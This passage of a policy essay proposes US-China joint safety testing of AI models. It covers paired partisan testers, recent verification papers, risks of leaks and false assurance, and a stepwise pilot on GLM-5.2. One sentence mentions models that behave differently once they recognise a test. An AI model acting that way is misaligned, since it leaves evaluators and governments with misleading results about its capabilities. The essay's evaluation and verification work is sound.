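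Two partisan testers with opposite biases can do much of a neutral tester's work. Take the earlier example, with its 30% starting chance of danger and the same honest test. A friendly tester hides half of its alarms, and a hostile tester invents alarms about half of the models that pass. If their tests make independent mistakes, the results mean the following:

| Friendly tester | Hostile tester | Chance of danger |
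|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 2.5% |
| Alarm | Alarm | 93% |
| Safe | Alarm | 30% |

Officials learn almost nothing when each tester reports what its own side would like to hear. If the two agree, however, their agreement is strong evidence, even though neither tester is trustworthy alone. Even if both tests missed the same dangerous models, two "safe" reports would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 4%.

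The United States and China could each nominate one tester and have both examine the same model. This avoids a long argument over which country is neutral. The arrangement fails if the two testers trade favours, for example by taking turns being lenient with each other's models.

### What Chinese and Western researchers propose

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares cooperation on verification methods, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. It considers whether working together would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information, or give one side a chance to do harm, for instance by tampering with a jointly built system. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable, but does not include joint evaluations in that group. Agreeing on a protocol is safer than running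 tests together because a protocol need not contain any result about a particular model.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. A claim such as "This model file solved fewer than four of these forty tasks in ten attempts each" is specific enough to check, whereas "Our models are safe" is too vague. The paper describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Observers would presumably belong to the first, and signed records from secure chips to the second.

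They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both governments accept will take more research, trials and discussion with officials and companies. Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both papers, so the two assessments are not fully independent. The newer paper's main contribution may be its authorship, which shows that researchers from both countries can agree on a text about checking each other's claims.

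Other Chinese scholars have argued for similar steps. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls for practical cooperation alongside competition. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, wants tests that third parties can repeat, and records that are not held only by developers. Both articles come from a Tsinghua University centre on security and strategy. They do not commit the Chinese government, but Beijing can more easily adopt a position that Chinese experts already defend in public.

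### Leaks, false assurance and wasted effort

Critics of joint testing worry that it would teach a rival something useful. A skilled American team that showed Chinese colleagues how to get the best performance from a hacking model would also teach them to hack better, and vice versa. Zhang and Du reply that the United States can cooperate on safety without trusting China or sharing its frontier models. Their argument works for tests on public models with public tools, where a rival could discover most of the techniques alone. It is much less convincing for secret models or an evaluator's best private methods, which should stay out of joint tests.

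The danger of false assurance is harder to answer. A joint result would carry more authority than one from either country alone, even if the test was weak. The Farsi runs show how a model can pass because it is incompetent, and a politician quoting the score would be unlikely to mention that. Ehsan also warns that two dominant companies could certify each other without improving safety, and two governments with companies to protect could do the same. The evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing how each failure happened and refusing to issue an overall verdict of "safe". The network did something like this when it said its exercise was about methods and the models' scores were not its main concern.

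Talks could also fail. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that past efforts have turned into "energetic airings of grievances" (Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*). At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now, saying the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He preferred standards and guidelines. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment was more hopeful about technical exchanges, including on models that behave differently once they recognise a test, because such exchanges can improve safety practice without binding either side (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). Lewis's objection is a fair argument for a small joint test, which would produce some of the data he finds missing.

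### A pilot with GLM-5.2

CAISI and CAICT could pilot joint tests on GLM-5.2, whose weights are already public. Asia Society considers CAISI indispensable to any serious discussion of testing, but says its sometimes politicised assessments of Chinese models make it a politically awkward formal counterpart. Singapore's institute could chair the pilot and, as a third laboratory, run the same tests.

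The tasks should also be public. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject for an exchange, since neither government wants those abilities to spread, while hacking is a source of dispute between them. But good questions about pathogens are dangerous to share, whereas old hacking puzzles with deliberately planted flaws reveal nothing new. The network's fraud and leakage tasks already exist in English and Mandarin.

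1. **Fix the model.** All three laboratories download GLM-5.2, compare hashes and register a common plan.
2. **Choose the tasks.** Singapore checks the 119 hacking puzzles for faults such as wrong file names, then keeps the 40 that GLM-5.2 solves closest to half the time. These show differences between laboratories best, though the scores will say little about how dangerous the model is.
3. **Run them with identical settings.** Each laboratory makes ten attempts at each puzzle, while one observer from each of the others watches. With 400 attempts per laboratory, chance should rarely produce a gap of more than about seven points. Anything larger needs an explanation.
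4. **Run them again with free settings.** Each laboratory now uses its own tools and instructions. A gap that appears only in this round comes from elicitation.
5. **Grade the fraud and leakage tasks blind.** Each laboratory runs the 156 tasks once in each language, which gives 936 logs in total. Singapore removes the laboratories' names, and graders from all three judge every log. At ten minutes each, that is about four weeks' work for one grader per laboratory.
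6. **Publish everything.** The logs, cancelled runs and disagreements come out together, with no verdict on whether GLM-5.2 is safe.

The pilot would succeed if the laboratories could explain why their scores differed, even if the scores never matched. If CAICT's graders called a log harmless and CAISI's called it fraud, the two governments would have found a disagreement about definitions, which secure hardware could not settle. They could then repeat the pilot with OpenAI's gpt-oss, so that graders from both countries also judge an American model.
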